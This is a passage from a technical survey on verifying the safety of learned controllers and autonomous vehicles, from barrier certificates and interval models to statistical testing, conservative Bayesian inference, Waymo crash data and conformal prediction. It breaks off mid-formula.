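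Mathiesen describes the term cT as at least as pessimistic as returning the system, before every step, to the safe state from which failure is most likely. The exponential B is a counterexample. A cart at the edge of the safe track fails at the next step with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but c is only about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. B is already close to 1 at the edge, so the risk there adds nothing to c. A barrier can therefore account for danger by being high in dangerous places or by rising, and designing a good one requires balancing the two.

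### Learning a barrier and checking it

When a system has several variables and an irregular unsafe region, a program has to find B. An established method restricts B to polynomials and adjusts the coefficients by *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which enforces the conditions during the search. However, the number of terms grows quickly, and a polynomial of degree 12 in six variables has 18,564.

A neural network barrier can take more varied shapes with a manageable number of weights. Training only reduces violations of the barrier conditions at sampled points, but the conditions must hold everywhere, so a separate program must check the finished network. The training needs no guarantee, because a barrier that violates the conditions will not pass the check.

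In Mathiesen's version, the training program draws points from the safe, unsafe and starting regions. For each point, it calculates an upper bound on the violation of the conditions within a small surrounding box, so that the network also learns to satisfy them between the points. It estimates the average of B at the next step from randomly drawn gusts. It minimises a combination of the violations and g + cT, concentrating first on a low limit and later on making the barrier valid.

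The check uses CROWN, the method of linear bounds described earlier for controllers. The new difficulty is the average over the noise, and the program handles it as follows:

1. It cuts the possible gusts into ranges.
2. Within each range, it finds a linear function of the state and the gust that B never exceeds after the step.
3. It averages this function over the gusts in the range, which requires only their mean, and multiplies the result by the range's probability.
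4. It adds the results and compares the total with a lower bound on the present B.

The outermost ranges are infinite, so the program uses the largest value B can take there. On the cart, if the finite ranges end at three standard deviations and B never exceeds 1, the tails can add 0.0027 to c, or 2.7% over ten steps. Ending the finite ranges at five standard deviations reduces the ten-step figure to about 6 in a million.

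Where the bounds are too loose, the program splits the region and checks again. If the result is still inconclusive, training resumes with the problematic points included. On three test systems, checks on a fixed grid of boxes proved nothing, while splitting gave limits on the probability of failure of 0.003% for a two-variable population model, 0.8% for a two-variable polynomial system and 13% for a three-variable car model. The best polynomial barriers gave 0.024% and 32% on the first two systems and ran out of memory on the car. They took minutes on the population model, while the neural barrier took a few hours.

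None of these three systems contains a learned controller (the car drives in a circle with fixed steering). For a learned controller, the check has to bound the controller, the plant and the barrier as one large function, so the bounds become looser and the program has to split more often.

### Cutting the state space into cells

If checking a neural barrier requires cells anyway, B can be constant in each cell. Mathiesen shows that linear programming can find the best values, given bounds on the probabilities of moving between cells. As the cells shrink, the limit on the probability of failure approaches the best that any barrier can give. It need not approach the true probability, because g + cT may remain loose even for the best B.

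Those bounds on the steps define an interval Markov model, so an analyst can also calculate the worst-case probability of failure without the barrier. For example, one of the cart's cells covers positions from 0.5 to 1. From the left edge, the cart's next position averages 0.25, and it has a 0.6% chance of landing in the same cell. From the right edge, the average is 0.5 and the chance is 50%, so the model gives this step a probability between 0.6% and 50%. If every range covers all positions in its cell, the model's worst-case probability of failure is at least as high as the true one. With the eight cells used earlier, working back over ten steps gives an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴³ for the cart.

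On the same cells, the interval model's limit is never worse than a barrier's. The barrier has to use one function for the whole run and add c at every step, while the interval model calculates a new failure probability for each number of remaining steps. The interval model can also calculate a lower bound on the risk, so the analyst can see how much of the limit may be due to coarse cells.

A model with 262,144 cells may need a range of probabilities for every pair of cells, which Mathiesen estimates would take 1.1 terabytes of memory to store. If the noise acts independently on each variable, the chance of landing in a box is the product of the chances for its sides. With eight divisions in each of six variables, a program can then store ranges for about 48 sides per cell instead of 262,144 boxes. This reduced the memory to 237 megabytes. It also tightened the limits, because the worst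 case is now restricted to combinations of probabilities that a product of the separate ranges allows.

### Problem sizes and run times

All the results below come from Mathiesen and cover ten steps. The first system follows the cart's rule on two axes, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, but it has a smaller safe region and starts off-centre.

| System | Variables | Method | Cells | Limit on failure | Time |
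|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart's rule on two axes | 2 | Polynomial, degree 36 | None | 0.8% | 8 min |
| Cart's rule on two axes | 2 | Neural barrier | 2,500 at first | 2.4% | 68 min |
| Cart's rule on two axes | 2 | One value per cell | 2,500 | 0.1% | 2 min |
| The same with two obstacles | 2 | Polynomial, degree 30 | None | 92.5% | 3 min |
| The same with two obstacles | 2 | Neural barrier | 24,336 at first | 6.4% | 71 min |
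| The same with two obstacles | 2 | One value per cell | 24,336 | 6.2% | 68 min |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | One value per cell | 480 | 0.1% | 1 min |
| Quadcopter | 6 | One value per cell | 46,656 | 8.8% | 2.8 h |
| Quadcopter | 8 | One value per cell | 128,000 | 44% | 11.6 h |
| Linear system | 6 | Interval model | 262,144 | 4.2% on average | 6 min |
| Linear system | 7 | Interval model | 2,097,152 | 4.8% on average | 3.9 h |
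| Neural model of a cart with a pendulum | 4 | Interval model | 192,000 | 99.6% on average | 13 min |

The interval rows give the limit averaged over all starting cells, while the other rows give the limit for the worst permitted start. The experiments also ran on different computers, so the times are only a rough guide.

The obstacles show how a barrier's shape affects the tightness of its limit on the failure probability. They are tiny, and one is close to the starting region. A polynomial barrier cannot rise to 1 at such a small obstacle and fall again immediately, so it is high almost everywhere. The other two barriers give much tighter limits of just over 6%, but these are still several times the true risk, which is below 1% according to a direct estimate. The cart passes near the obstacles mainly at the first step, but a barrier must satisfy the same condition there for all ten steps.

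More variables make the limits looser and slower to compute. For the quadcopter with eight variables, simulations suggested a failure probability of around 5%, but the limit was 44%. Its division into 128,000 cells gives only about four intervals per variable.

The cart with a pendulum is the hardest case and perhaps the most relevant, since its motion is described by a neural network with two layers of 256 units. The interval model put the average probability of staying safe between 0.4% and 77%, a range too wide to be of much use to an engineer. The limit for the pendulum with a neural controller is very good, but that system has only two variables and starts close to upright. These methods can therefore handle learned components, but the published results do not yet include tight limits for learned systems with many variables.

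### When the noise differs from the model

The limits so far assume that the analyst knows the noise distribution. Suppose that 999 gusts in 1,000 are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.061, and the remaining one is a push of 2.5 to the left or right. The gusts still have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, but any one of the strong gusts pushes the cart off the safe track, so the true probability of failure over ten steps is now about 1%.

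| Method | Limit for normal gusts | What it uses about the gusts | Holds with the strong gusts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = x²/4 | 8.75% | Mean and variance | Yes |
| B = x⁴/16 | 0.41% | Averages up to the fourth power | No |
| Cutting off gusts at 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | Probability of a gust above 1 | No |
| B = e^(25(x² − 4)) | 2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | The whole distribution | No |
| Interval model, eight cells | 10⁻⁴³ | The whole distribution | No |

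The worst limit in the table is the only one that survives. It holds for every distribution with this mean and variance, so it has to allow for rare strong gusts. The fourth-power barrier would give a valid limit of 2.8% if the analyst recalculated c for the new gusts. The tiny numbers further down depend on gusts ten or more standard deviations from the mean, which nobody has observed. (Rounding errors in the computer also matter at this scale, and Mathiesen's work leaves them aside.)

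Even if gusts are normally distributed, a wrong standard deviation affects the two barriers very differently. If the true value is 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the quadratic barrier's limit on the probability of failure rises to 16.25%. The exponential barrier's average becomes infinite, which voids its certificate, and the true probability of failure is more than 10²⁴ times the certified limit.

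Adding a steady wind of 0.1 to the original gusts changes the average push and raises the quadratic limit from 8.75% to 12.1%. This is a reason to be wary of models that represent their own errors as random noise. Mathiesen's model of a wheeled robot adds normal noise to represent the error from calculating continuous motion in discrete steps. *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) adds zero-mean normal noise to neural models of a cart and pendulum before converting them into interval models. But a network's error in a given state is the same every time. Ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically add up to about 0.3, while ten equal errors of 0.1 add up to 1.

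ten Voorde criticises earlier research for proving guarantees about a network model without asking whether they apply to the machine, and therefore compares the model's trajectories with those of the system it was trained to imitate. This can reveal a poor model, but a few matching trajectories cannot confirm a small probability of failure.

An analyst who doesn't know the distribution of gusts can use recorded gusts instead. Mathiesen does this by requiring the barrier to satisfy a stricter condition for nearly all gusts and assuming the worst value of B for the rest. For a simulated pendulum modelled by a neural network, about 3.4 million samples gave an upper limit of 0.5% on the probability of failure, with 99.9999999% confidence. An earlier method would have needed 8 × 10¹³ samples for the same confidence. A sample of 3.4 million gusts would include about 3,400 of the strong gusts in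 the example above.

The samples must be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will later be used. Sensors record positions rather than gusts, so the analyst has to calculate each gust as the difference between the recorded and predicted positions. If the plant equation is slightly wrong, the sample includes its error. An error in the published equation can be harder to notice. Mathiesen found that, with the parameters in an earlier paper, the population model grows without limit, although the paper reported it as safe. The program that produced that result used a different equation from the one in print.

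## How many test runs are needed to bound a failure rate?

A limit calculated from a model of the plant and its noise is only as accurate as the model. A tester can avoid relying on a model by running the real closed loop many times, counting the failures, and calculating how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. This works for any controller, including one whose network is too large to analyse. However, the tester has to assume that each run is an independent random draw from the operating domain, and showing that a failure rate is very low takes an enormous number of runs.

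### Runs without a failure

Suppose every run fails with the same unknown probability p, and no run affects another. Then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses a small probability δ, such as 5%, and rules out every p that would make a clean series less likely than δ. The largest p that remains is

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For δ = 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence, this is roughly 3/n.

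| Evidence without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 runs | 13.9% |
| 2,995 runs | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5,990 runs | 1 in 2,000 |
| About 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 1 in a billion per hour |

The third row fits the cart with the hidden fault, which fails from one random start in 2,000. That cart has a 5% chance of getting through 5,990 random starts without a failure, and a worse cart has a smaller chance. The procedure therefore rejects a system that breaks the limit at least 95% of the time. This 95% is not the probability that a system that passed is good, because if nearly all the systems a company submits are bad, most of those that pass may be bad too.

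### Runs with failures

When k of the n runs fail, the *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail, so the left side is the probability of k failures or fewer. With k = 0, the equation gives the earlier formula. For the Apollo scenario with collisions in 4 of 20 runs, the upper limit is 40%, twice the observed rate. For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a single failure raises the number of runs required from 2,995 to 4,742.

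*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in an acceptance test for buyers who receive a controller as a sealed program. A run fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget. Both conditions are needed because a controller could avoid every safety violation by giving up at once. The buyer accepts the controller if the upper limit on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is no more than 5%. Acceptance requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

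The team trained four controllers for each of three simulated robots and ran each controller 10,000 times in every test setting. Without added noise, only two of the twelve controllers passed. The best, which steered a four-legged robot, failed in 0.81% of runs, with an upper limit of 1.04% on its failure rate.

A controller for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of runs and was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate, 5.10%, exceeded the threshold. With noise added to its motor commands, it failed in 4.44% of runs and passed. The noise probably did not make it safer, since chance alone shifts such a rate by about 0.2 percentage points between batches of 10,000 runs. The method's map of acceptable conditions is therefore partly random wherever the true failure rate is close to the threshold.

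To save runs, GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small sample and continuing only while a pass still looks feasible. The Clopper-Pearson bound is not valid here, because it assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is just over 5%, and the tester passes the system if it has no failures after 45 runs, at most one after 77, or at most two after 105. The chance of a wrong pass is then nearly 18% instead of 10%.

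### Comparing robot controllers

Sequential tests correct for these repeated looks at the data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) cites one such test, by Snyder and colleagues (2025), for comparing two learned controllers, which roboticists call *policies*. The conclusion remains statistically valid whenever testers stop, so they need fewer trials to establish a clear difference than a slight one.

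Robotics researchers need such methods because they typically compare policies with only 20 to 30 real trials. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. With 25 trials each, the difference between their observed success rates has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as large as the true difference. The worse policy will do at least as well as the better one in about one comparison in five. Badithela and colleagues cite the Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study of *large behaviour models*, which learn many tasks at once, as an example of better practice. The institute compared these models with single-task policies in side-by-side trials on real robots, added simulated trials, and analysed both statistically.

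Their own method, SureSim, uses many simulated runs to get more out of a few real ones. Testers repeat each real trial in a simulator, which shows how far the simulator's scores are off. They then calculate

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

If the simulator averages 0.8 but real scores average 0.1 lower in the paired trials, the estimated real average is 0.7. The correction removes the simulator's bias, whatever its size. It also narrows the confidence interval, but only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

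In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate was tested on other objects. With 60 real objects, each attempted five times (300 runs), and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim narrowed the width of the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Real testing alone would have needed over 25% more objects to match this. For a larger model called π₀, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20% when the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, but gave no reduction when the correlation was close to zero.

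Beyond a few thousand simulated runs, the interval stops shrinking because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the real trials. The guarantee also requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. In the experiments they came from a separate digital collection, which the team filtered for similar objects, so the guarantee probably holds only approximately. An interval 0.16 wide can help a laboratory choose between policies, but it is far too wide to detect a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

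### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the classic case that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, some systems have to be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. For the last row of the table above, for example, testing 1,000 machines at once would still take 342 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test by more than half.

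If a tester initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that the next s hours will also be failure-free is t/(t + s). For example, after a year without a failure, the probability of another failure-free year is only 1/2.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one death. Showing that they are 20% better would take about 5 billion miles if deaths occur at that lower rate. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 54 with human drivers and 43 with driverless cars, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

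### Adding what is known before the test

The infeasibility argument applies when testing is the only evidence, but an engineer usually has other evidence, such as proofs about parts of the system. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. The assessor expresses earlier knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the results. But when tests produce few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can justify in detail.

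*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini, Zhao and others have developed, asks the assessor for much less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with this statement. If there have been no failures, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is at least

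θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In their example, the goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the claim is that the car's rate is no higher than human drivers'. If the assessor is initially 90% confident that the car meets the goal, 95% confidence in the claim requires 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million. If the initial confidence is 10%, 95% confidence in the claim requires 476 million.

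Converting confidence to odds explains the difference. To raise confidence from 90% to 95%, the test has to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of only 2.1. Starting from 10%, the factor is 171. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no test miles, so much of the conclusion can come from the prior.

The prior therefore needs evidence other than the test miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations and verifying a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning. Confidence in such a subsystem should reflect how many similar systems, verified in the same way, later turned out to be free of faults. Learned components have hardly any such record. Zhao and colleagues also concede that an assessor may not be able to justify the prior belief for a goal as strict as the one in their example.

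The method cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however much failure-free driving is observed, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. It also requires many more miles when there are fatalities. With 43 fatalities, supporting a claim 20% below the human rate would take 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. The cautious method counts only belief in the engineering goal towards the claim, so it needs enough miles to make that goal credible again despite the deaths.

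Prior confidence in the system also doesn't make a claim of 1 failure in a billion hours practical to test. Even with 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal 100 times stricter, the test still takes about 86,000 years.

### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, which also requires that no fatal crash occurred and that the system stayed the same throughout.

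Published comparisons rely on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. At the 2013 human rate, the expected number of fatalities over that distance is only 0.6, so even a fleet no safer than human drivers would probably have had none. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than for human drivers. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

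The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, has since reached a similar result. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

Some of the difference between cities may come from how people report crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. Driverless car companies report under different rules and don't have to publish their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

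There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, since large reductions appear in both the company's analyses and an independent one. The evidence is much weaker for fatal crashes and for streets where the cars haven't driven.

### When runs depend on one another

All these calculations require independent runs, so a run has to be defined sensibly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a driverless car continue or intervene. They count each decision as a trial but acknowledge that successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

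Suppose a monitor makes 50,000 decisions without an error. If the decisions are independent, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.006% at 95% confidence. But if they come from 500 encounters, and the 100 decisions in each encounter are always all right or all wrong, there are only 500 independent trials. The limit is then 0.6%, a hundred times higher.

Logs can also be hard to interpret. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the log cannot show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Some logs record that the monitor erred but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad find that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to be cautious.

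### When tests do not match use

A representative sample contains each situation as often as it occurs in service. Suppose the cart with the hidden fault passes 5,990 starts drawn evenly from −1 to 1, but its users always start it between 0.7 and 0.8. The fault, which lies between 0.731 and 0.732, then causes a failure in 1% of starts instead of 0.05%.

A tester who knows how much the two distributions differ can correct the limit. If no start is more than r times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in the test. Here r is 20, so the limit of 1 in 2,000 becomes 1 in 100. If users can start the cart somewhere the test never does, r is infinite and the test gives no limit on the failure rate in use.

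For a car or a robot, few people know these frequencies well, and a small change in conditions can greatly change the failure rate. In experiments by GS and colleagues, a simulated car failed in 4.60% of runs, but in 74% after they added moderate noise to its sensor readings. The 10,000 earlier runs had measured the first rate accurately but could not be used to predict the second.

### After a software update

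Strictly, the count of failure-free runs must restart after every software update, because the formula assumes that every run has the same failure probability and an update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 15 million miles a month and receives new software every month. It would need more than 18 months to collect 275 million miles, so no version would complete the test. The fleet's total mileage is evidence about the average failure rate of all the versions that contributed to it, which may differ from the current version's rate.

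Fixing a fault has the same effect. If the team testing the faulty cart finds the fault on run 1,500 and retrains the network, the 1,499 clean runs before it no longer count.

Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful if the update was small, so Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles required in their earlier example.

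| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional clean miles for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the assessor no longer states a direct belief that the new version meets the engineering goal, only that it is probably no worse than the old one. An assessor with direct evidence about the new version should use it as well.

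An extremely long clean record for the old version can increase the number of test miles the new version needs. The record makes it very likely that the old version was excellent, but the assessor still allows a 20% chance that the new one is worse. In the least favourable case, the new version is then just bad enough to break the limit, and only miles driven by the new version can rule that out.

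Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which supports 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter runs can replace about 120 summer runs, and that each further winter run adds less. The exact number replaced is doubtful, because they report a guaranteed confidence of 84.4% for 200 summer runs and no winter runs, but their stated assumptions guarantee only 82.7%. They leave software updates to future work.

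Successive versions of a system usually improve, but this trend cannot rule out a new fault in the latest update. For example, test drivers of automated cars record *disengagements*, moments when a human takes over, and these often become less frequent over time. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts from this trend useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

Engineers have better grounds for keeping evidence from earlier versions if the system has a safety subsystem that doesn't change. If that subsystem prevents most accidents whatever the learned part does, the overall accident rate may stay roughly constant across updates. But a new version can create dangers that the subsystem can't handle, so engineers have to check after each update that it still prevents most accidents.

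A company can also limit harm by releasing vehicles in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which the company needs enough confidence in safety for a limited period of operation, rather than proof in advance for the fleet's whole lifetime. Operation without failures in that period then supports the next stage. The same arithmetic applies, but fewer people are exposed to the risk while there is little evidence.

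## What can recorded runs show when no trusted model exists?

A failure count records only whether each run passed, while a recording also shows where the system went and how close it came to failing. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses recorded runs to construct a region that contains the entire next trajectory with a stated probability. It doesn't require a plant equation, a noise distribution or access to the controller's network, but the recorded runs must be representative of the next one.

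### From recorded runs to a region

Suppose nobody knows how strong the gusts on the cart's track are. A tester starts the cart at x = 1, records ten steps, and repeats this several times. The still-air trajectory (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on) serves as the prediction. The usual version of the method, *split* conformal prediction, keeps the data behind the prediction separate from the data that set the size of the region:

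1. Fix the prediction.
2. Record K new runs, called calibration runs.
3. Give each run a score, its largest deviation from the prediction at any step.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
5. Take the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted chance that the next run leaves the region.
6. Widen the prediction by this score in both directions at every step.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the tester takes the largest score. If that score is 0.16, the region spans 0.34 to 0.66 at the first step, 0.09 to 0.41 at the second, and so on. The next run stays inside this region for all ten steps with probability at least 95%.

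If the 19 recorded runs and the next one all come from the same conditions, each of the twenty is equally likely to have the largest score. The next run leaves the tube only if its score is the largest, which has a 1 in 20 chance. With 18 recorded runs the chance would be 1 in 19, or 5.3%, so 19 is the minimum for 95%. For a chance of one in a million, the minimum is 999,999 runs, so conformal prediction doesn't avoid the huge sample sizes that failure counts require.

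The argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the K + 1 scores is equally probable. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. If the wind strengthens during the day, the last run is more likely to have the largest score, so the scores are not exchangeable. Tuning the prediction on the calibration runs also breaks exchangeability, because it tends to make their scores smaller than the next run's. Each run produces only one score, so the steps within it may depend on one another in any way, and longer runs don't require more calibration runs. If the tester instead calibrated each of the ten steps separately at 95%, the chance of leaving the region at some step could be as high as 50%.

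In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) survey the method's use in autonomous systems with learned components. They count the freedom to choose the score among its main strengths. The score may be a perception system's error in estimating position or a planner's error in forecasting where a pedestrian will walk. A tester could score each run by the cart's largest distance from the centre and compare the resulting bound with the limit of 2.

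A poorly chosen score still gives a valid region, but the region may be too large to be useful. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each deviation by its typical size for that variable and step, measured on separate training runs. In a simulated system with five state variables, one twenty times as noisy as the others, leaving out this division made the final region's volume 554 times as large.

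### Average coverage and the region in hand

The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs as well as over the next run. A team that calibrates once gets one region, and its *coverage*, the share of future runs that it contains, may be lower. With 19 runs, coverage is below 95% whenever none of them is among the 5% of runs with the largest scores, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. About one team in twenty would get a region that covers less than 85.4% of future runs.

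The team needs a more cautious rule to be confident about the particular region it has computed. It can record 59 runs and set the region's limit at the largest score. The chance that none of these runs falls in the worst 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the region covers at least 95% of future runs. Statisticians call such a guarantee *probably approximately correct* (PAC). "Approximately" refers to the 5% of runs that the region may miss, and "probably" to the chance that it misses more than 5%.

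The same reasoning applies if the team uses a score other than the largest. If j scores are larger than the one it uses, coverage falls short when at most j of the calibration runs come from the worst 5%.

| Calibration runs | Score used | Average coverage | Chance that the region covers less than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest | 95.0% | 38% |
| 59 | Largest | 98.3% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Fifth largest | 95.0% | 44% |
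| 100 | Second largest | 98.0% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 95.0% | 48% |

Huang and colleagues checked the two rows for 100 runs by repeating the calibration 1,000 times in simulation. Coverage fell below 95% in 44.2% of the repetitions when they used the fifth-largest score and in 3.7% when they used the second-largest. The cautious rule made the final region 27% larger in volume, but only 6% larger with 1,000 calibration runs.

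As the last row shows, if the team aims only for 95% coverage on average, extra data make a shortfall smaller but not rarer. With 1,000 runs, coverage typically differs from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points. The cautious rule is the right one for safety analysis because engineers rely on one region, not on the average of many.

### The scenario approach

In the cart example, the calibration data determine only the width of the tube. The *scenario approach*, which comes from optimisation, lets them determine its shape as well. The tester chooses a family of regions with d adjustable numbers and finds the smallest one that contains all N recorded runs, the "scenarios". If the optimisation problem is convex (mixing two acceptable settings gives another acceptable one), the probability that this region misses more than a share ε of future runs is at most

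Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

Roughly, at most d of the runs determine the region, and the others serve as tests of it. With one adjustable number (d = 1), the formula is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which again gives 59 runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Adding adjustable widths lets the cart's tube fit the runs more closely, but requires more runs. If the tube may have different widths to the left and right, d is 2 and the tester needs 93 runs. With separate left and right widths at each of the ten steps, d is 20 and the tester needs about 550.

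The tester may also discard k runs that make the region large. In the theorem that Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) use in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, the sum then goes up to k + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(k + d − 1, k). For a tube of one width, discarding one run raises the number of runs needed from 59 to 93.

Discarding the k largest scores and using the next one is the same as picking a rank in conformal prediction. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, showed how to derive well-known guarantees of either method from the other. A 2026 paper with the same main title extends the connection to general procedures for discarding scenarios, which engineers use in controller design. It describes the result as mainly of interpretive value, since the guarantee is no stronger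 than the classical one. Dietrich and colleagues show that the two methods produce the same region when their settings match.

The choice between the scenario approach and conformal prediction is therefore largely practical. The scenario approach can use the same data to design and certify a region. The bounds above require a convex problem, but versions for non-convex problems calculate the guarantee after the region has been found. Conformal prediction accepts any predictor, including a neural network, but needs separate calibration runs.

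If a region already exists, the tester can use the *holdout method*, which counts how many fresh runs leave the region and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound. Combining this method with conformal prediction is risky because the tester must fix α before seeing the data. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an earlier study set α from the observed number of runs that left the region. A correct version has to allow for every number that could have occurred. When none of 59 runs leaves the region, this correction raises the upper limit on the share of runs that leave it from 5% to 11.3%.

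### Models built from recordings

A tube shows where runs go, but it can't be used to check the order of events, such as whether a robot always visits a charging point before it enters a corridor. *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (Coppola, 2026) describes how to build finite models from data for checking this order. For a deterministic system with unknown equations, the analyst divides the states into cells, starts the system at random points, and records the sequence of cells in each run. Each short sequence that occurs becomes a state of the model, and transitions link states whose sequences overlap.

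The analyst's earlier model, calculated cell by cell, allowed the cart to stay in the cell from 0.5 to 1 forever. In real runs, the cart is never there three times in a row, so a model built from recorded sequences of three cells would not contain this false behaviour. Longer sequences make the model more precise, but there are more of them to observe.

The guarantee is again probabilistic, because a rare sequence may be missing from the recordings. It also covers only runs of the recorded length, unless the analyst has prior knowledge of the system. When the equations are known but the noise distribution is not, Coppola uses noise samples to estimate ranges for the step probabilities, which gives an interval MDP. The thesis applies data-driven abstractions to a charging rule for lithium-ion batteries produced by reinforcement learning. The rule balances fast charging against wear, but the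 evidence for it comes from an electrochemical model of the battery.

### Covering most runs is not enclosing all states

The main objection to all these methods is that they can miss rare failures, as the cart with the hidden fault shows. Suppose the cart starts at a random position between −1 and 1 in still air. After one step it is almost always within 0.5 of the centre, but a start between 0.731 and 0.732 takes it to a narrow strip around 2.23. A region of ±0.5 covers 99.95% of runs, far more than the required 95%, but leaves out every run that fails. A set of 59 recorded runs has a 97% chance of containing no failures.

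Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, therefore measure the error as a distance, which includes how far the farthest missed state lies from the region. For the cart this distance is 1.73, although the region misses only 0.05% of the probability. They prove that a guarantee about probability implies one about distance if the set of starting states has no thin spikes, the system limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate, and the sampling does not neglect any part of the starting set.

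Even then, the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of state variables n. With fewer than

(e^(LT) · R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

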